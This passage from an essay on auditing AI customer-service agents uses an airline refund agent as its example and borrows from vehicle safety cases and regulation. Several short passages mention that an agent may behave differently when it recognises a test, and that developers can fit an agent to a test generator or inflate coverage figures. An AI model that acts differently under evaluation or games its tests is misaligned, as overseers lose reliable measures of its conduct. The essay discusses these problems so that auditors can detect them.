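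The RAVE checklist comes closer to what the airline needs. It is for studies that compare automated vehicles' crash records with those of human drivers. As Lin and colleagues describe it, researchers should match the crashes they count to the distance driven, and account for geography, road type, operating conditions and ODD. A version for agents could require reporting the number of conversations behind each failure rate, broken down by kind of request.

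### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also borrowed the safety case from engineering. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include it in their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares frontier AI safety cases with established practice in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and finds that they leave out much of the method used there.

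Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that these safety cases begin too late. The case for releasing a finished model usually rests on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft, by comparison, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. The researchers want safety cases to cover a system's whole life, from early design choices to retirement. They also found gaps in the reasoning. One published example gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

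A safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made. An audited evaluation could easily become one too. The auditor might confirm that all the logs are complete and the coverage figure is correct, while nobody asks why the agent can pay out 5,000 euros without approval.

The criticism is fair for companies that train models, because they can change the training data or the design. It applies less well to the airline, which buys an agent built on another company's model and can't inspect how that model was trained. The airline can document little beyond test results and its own controls, such as a limit on refunds. It can still keep records from the beginning, including which tools it decided not to give the agent and why.

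Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety arguments into hard standards, because a safety case has to fit its context and change with the system. A common specification language is compatible with this objection as long as it standardises how people write down the conditions and leaves the safety argument to them.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using formal specifications to audit agents depends on five premises:

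1. People can name the conditions that affect the agent's results, and software can read them from logs.
2. Generated tests have the attributes on their labels.
3. The agent behaves similarly enough within a cell, meaning one combination of attribute values, for a few tests to be informative.
4. The airline can record its deployment using the same attributes.
5. An outsider can draw fresh tests and run them.

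If all five premises were true, an outside auditor could check what an evaluation covered, see where the tests differ from real use, and estimate how well the agent would do there. Weaker conclusions need fewer of them. For example, to establish that no test included a German-speaking passenger with conflicting records, the auditor needs correct labels but no assumption about how the agent behaves within a cell.

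### Can people name the conditions that matter?

No list of conditions will be complete, because a model may respond to features that nobody thought to record. Ryan and McDermid made the same argument about vehicles. Some attributes also require judgement.

The airline can measure how much this matters, though. Suppose the test results, weighted by how often each kind of request occurs, predict a success rate of 73%. Staff then examine 400 randomly chosen real conversations and find that the agent handled 260 (65%) correctly. The margin of error is just under five points, so if the prediction itself comes from enough tests, the shortfall is probably not due to chance. The specification may lack an important attribute, the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, or the staff may have graded more strictly than the software. Staff could start looking for the cause by reading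 the 140 failures.

A close match would be encouraging but not conclusive, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The airline should compare the results for each common kind of request as well as the total. This is still better than asking experts whether the list looks complete, and it takes only a few days of staff time.

### Do the tests match their labels?

Language models that write tests make frequent mistakes, so a test labelled "refund with conflicting records" might contain records that agree. The risk is much smaller for attributes that a program sets directly. If the program writes 184 euros on the receipt and 142 euros in the database, the auditor can confirm the conflict with a simple query. The simulated passenger's messages are harder to check, since the language model that writes them may fail to mention the refund or reveal the answer.

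If one label in ten is wrong, a condition with only one test has a 10% chance of being untested even though the report counts it as covered. With three tests, the chance falls to 0.1% if the errors are independent, but they may well not be. A model that misunderstands an instruction once will probably misunderstand it every time, in which case all three tests will have the same fault.

A random sample of the whole test set might therefore miss a condition for which every label is wrong. The auditor would do better to read at least one test for each important condition and report how many labels were wrong. This takes time, but the auditor doesn't need to be a programmer.

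### Does the agent behave similarly within a cell?

This is the least secure of the five premises. Two refund requests can have the same recorded attributes but differ in a single phrase that changes what the agent does.

Suppose the agent passes 40% of its tests on refunds with conflicting records. It might have a 40% chance of handling each request correctly, or it might always succeed on 40% of the requests and always fail on the rest. The auditor can distinguish these cases by running ten requests five times each. In the first case, about one request in ten will give the same result all five times. In the second, every request will, which means the cell is too broad and somebody should look for the attribute that separates the successes from the failures.

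For a forecast, large differences within a cell are tolerable if the sampler draws requests from that cell in roughly the same proportions as real use. The 40% will still be a reasonable estimate of the average. But an average gives little protection against a dishonest passenger who finds a wording that always produces an undeserved refund, because that passenger can reuse it and share it. The airline also needs adversarial testing and a hard limit on payments, however many cells its evaluation covers.

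### Can the airline record deployment in the same terms?

Car regulators' experience suggests that this will be difficult even where the law requires reporting. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, but Lin and colleagues note that companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, that early reports may be unverified, and that several reports may concern the same crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission was still proposing ways to make the UN rules' classes of reportable events more objective and measurable in October 2026.

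Airlines would run into similar problems. One might count any difference between a receipt and the database as a conflict, while another counts only differences above five euros. A formal specification helps here because it can include the counting rule as code. Both airlines could run the same code on their own records and share the totals without revealing any conversations. If the agent's software recorded the attributes during each conversation, they would also have much less work reconstructing the conditions later.

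An evaluation that reports totals also needs to report the denominator. An agent with 40 wrong refunds in 10,000 conversations has a failure rate of 0.4%, while one with 25 in 2,000 has a rate of 1.25%. An airline that saw only the number of wrong refunds would prefer the agent with the higher failure rate.

The premise therefore holds reasonably well for attributes that software can read, but it is much weaker for those that somebody has to judge.

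### Can an outsider draw fresh tests?

The UN Regulation already provides for something similar, confirmatory testing, in which an assessor chooses some tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the relevant paragraph, says the choice should depend on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may use simulation for tests that the simulator can credibly represent. Fresh tests are easier to arrange for an airline's agent than for a car, because the auditor needs a copy of a database instead of a test track.

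They also work against memorised answers, like those of the script that replayed a model's clicks. But a determined developer who has the specification can generate a million practice cases and train the agent on them. In the airline program above, the two fares always differ by 5 to 100 euros when a passenger requests a refund. An agent could learn to rely on that, and doing so would help it on every fresh draw from the same program.

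So the auditor should change parts of the program that the developer hasn't seen changed. The fares could differ by two euros, or a different language model could play the passenger. If the agent passes 90% of the ordinary draws but 70% of the altered ones, then probably either the developer has fitted the agent to the program or the altered tests are harder. Running an older version of the agent on both sets would help separate these explanations.

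The other obstacle is access, because an outsider can't test an agent that the developer refuses to share, and many software contracts restrict testing. A researcher or a passenger has no power to demand access, but the vehicle authority can withhold approval until it gets what it needs. An airline has some of the same power before it signs a contract, if it makes the right to run fresh tests a condition of purchase.

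### Specifications that flatter the agent

Whoever writes the specification can also influence the result. Suppose a specification lists ten conditions and the tests cover six, for 60% coverage. If the developer adds thirty harmless conditions, such as the day of the week and the passenger's preferred seat, and tests them all, coverage rises to 90%, although the four difficult conditions remain untested. Defining wider bins or requiring fewer combinations would inflate coverage in a similar way.

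A developer could also exclude refunds with conflicting records from the agent's domain. The first airline agent then scores 95%, because only simple booking changes remain. Whether this is cheating depends on how the agent handles such refunds in use. If it recognises them and passes them to staff, the narrower domain is honest and probably sensible. The airline can check this in the logs.

It should also ask what share of its requests falls inside the domain. If 60% of requests were simple changes, the agent would complete 57% of all requests successfully and leave 40% to staff. A developer who reports this share alongside the score gains much less by leaving out difficult requests.

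Narrowing the domain affects comparisons with people, too. The EU's 2022 driving rules define unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the ODD. By the same logic, if an agent handles only simple changes, the airline should compare its record with the staff's record on simple changes. Staff might get 99% of those right and far fewer of the refunds, so comparing the agent with their overall record would make it look better than it is.

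The most effective safeguard is to have someone other than the developer write the core list of conditions. For example, a group of airlines could agree on the conditions that every customer-service agent must face, and developers could add conditions freely but remove them only with a stated reason. The airlines would still miss some conditions, and a common list would encourage developers to prepare for exactly the conditions on it. But it would remove the easiest forms of manipulation, and the airlines could update it from their own records.

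### Coverage as compliance data

If regulators or large customers start asking for coverage figures, people will be tempted to read a high figure as proof of safety. This has already happened with other driving data. California required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are the occasions when the automated system gave up control or a person took over. The state's vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, but outsiders have used them to compare companies. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will tend to report fewer disengagements than one that runs the same software in a city centre.

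Lin and colleagues identify four ways such comparisons go wrong. The measured event may not represent the ability being assessed, the number of opportunities for failure may be unknown, the conditions may differ, and companies may collect the data differently. Coverage figures have all four problems. They count the conditions the agent reached but not whether it handled them, they don't show how often each condition occurs, each developer may use a different list of conditions, and the developer usually decides which runs to count.

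Better data reduce these problems but don't remove them. Lin and colleagues discuss a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. It was much more informative than a count of incidents because it related crashes to distance. But the detailed mileage came from Waymo, which had an interest in the outcome. Evaluations of agents will often rely on the developer's data too, since the developer has the most complete logs.

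As a remedy, they propose an "evaluation contract", which states the assumptions behind a comparison before anyone interprets the data. For the airline's agent, it might contain these entries:

| What the contract states | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Ability | Resolving passengers' requests according to the fare rules |
| Measured outcome | Correct bookings and payments at the end of the conversation |
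| Opportunities for failure | Number of conversations for each kind of request |
| Domain | Version 3 of the specification, with refunds of up to 200 euros |
| Origin of the data | All conversations in October, including those that broke off |
| Comparison | The airline's staff, handling the same kinds of request |

A formal specification would make the domain entry exact, and its code could count the conversations. It wouldn't determine what counts as a correct payment or whether the comparison with staff is fair. No one has tested whether the proposal would prevent misunderstanding, and people who ignored the California department's description of its own reports might ignore a contract too.

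The UN Regulation treats coverage more cautiously than Foretellix does when it describes reasonable coverage as "a pass/fail criterion for the safety case". In the provisions Foretellix quotes, a manufacturer can fail for testing too few conditions, but it can't pass on coverage alone, because it must also show that the vehicle drove safely in the conditions it tested.
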